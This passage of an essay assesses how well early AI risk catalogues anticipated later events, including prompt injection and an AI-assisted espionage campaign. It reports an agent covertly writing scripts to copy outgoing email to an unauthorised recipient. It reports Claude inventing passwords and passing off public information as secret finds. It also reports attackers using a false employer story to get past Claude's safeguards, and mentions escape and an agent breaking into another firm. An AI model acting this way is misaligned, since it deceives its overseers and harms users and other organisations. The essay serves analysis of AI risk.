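The catalogues partly foresaw that people would manipulate models through their inputs. Yampolskiy mentioned lies, blackmail and a "cognitive (meme) virus". He did not foresee that a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text in the same form and may confuse the two. An attacker can therefore hide commands in a web page or an email that the model will read, which is called "prompt injection". Defences against it may cause other problems. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that training its models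 to resist prompt injection had caused this.

The early writers also expected an AI's abilities to be more even than those of language models. They usually described an AI passing from below human level to above it in almost everything. Sotala's "crucial capabilities" were an exception, but they concerned differences between fields, whereas language models are uneven within a single job. During the espionage campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. It also claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This protection is weak because it will shrink as the models become more reliable.

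### Vague or early?

The lists may have scored well because they were vague enough to fit almost any outcome. Almost any AI accident fits one of Yampolskiy's cells, and Leslie's 1996 heading, "Disasters connected with computers", is similarly broad. Sotala's "something else" fits anything by definition. Some of the hits also described what was already happening, since Watson had sworn and companies were putting narrow AI online without confining it.

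The other reading is that the catalogues named the right mechanisms early. The evidence for this is in single sentences rather than tables, and the best test of a sentence is whether it could have been wrong. Yampolskiy's point about lying passes. Most software in 2015 had no concept of an employer, so no one could deceive it about who employed it, and the warning would have meant little if AI had stayed that way. The passage on generated email also passes, because programs of that time wrote text that soon stopped making sense. The prediction of escape through a software flaw is less impressive, since security engineers already expected attackers to look for one.

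The first reading is right about the tables, and the second is right about perhaps half a dozen passages, most of them on misuse. Even those passages don't describe a company selling the AI to the attacker, or an agent breaking into another firm to pass an exam. A developer could have learned from them which weaknesses to test for, but not which products or customers to watch. The warning about lying was specific enough to act on, but in 2025 attackers still used a false story about an employer to get past Claude's training for long enough to break into several organisations.
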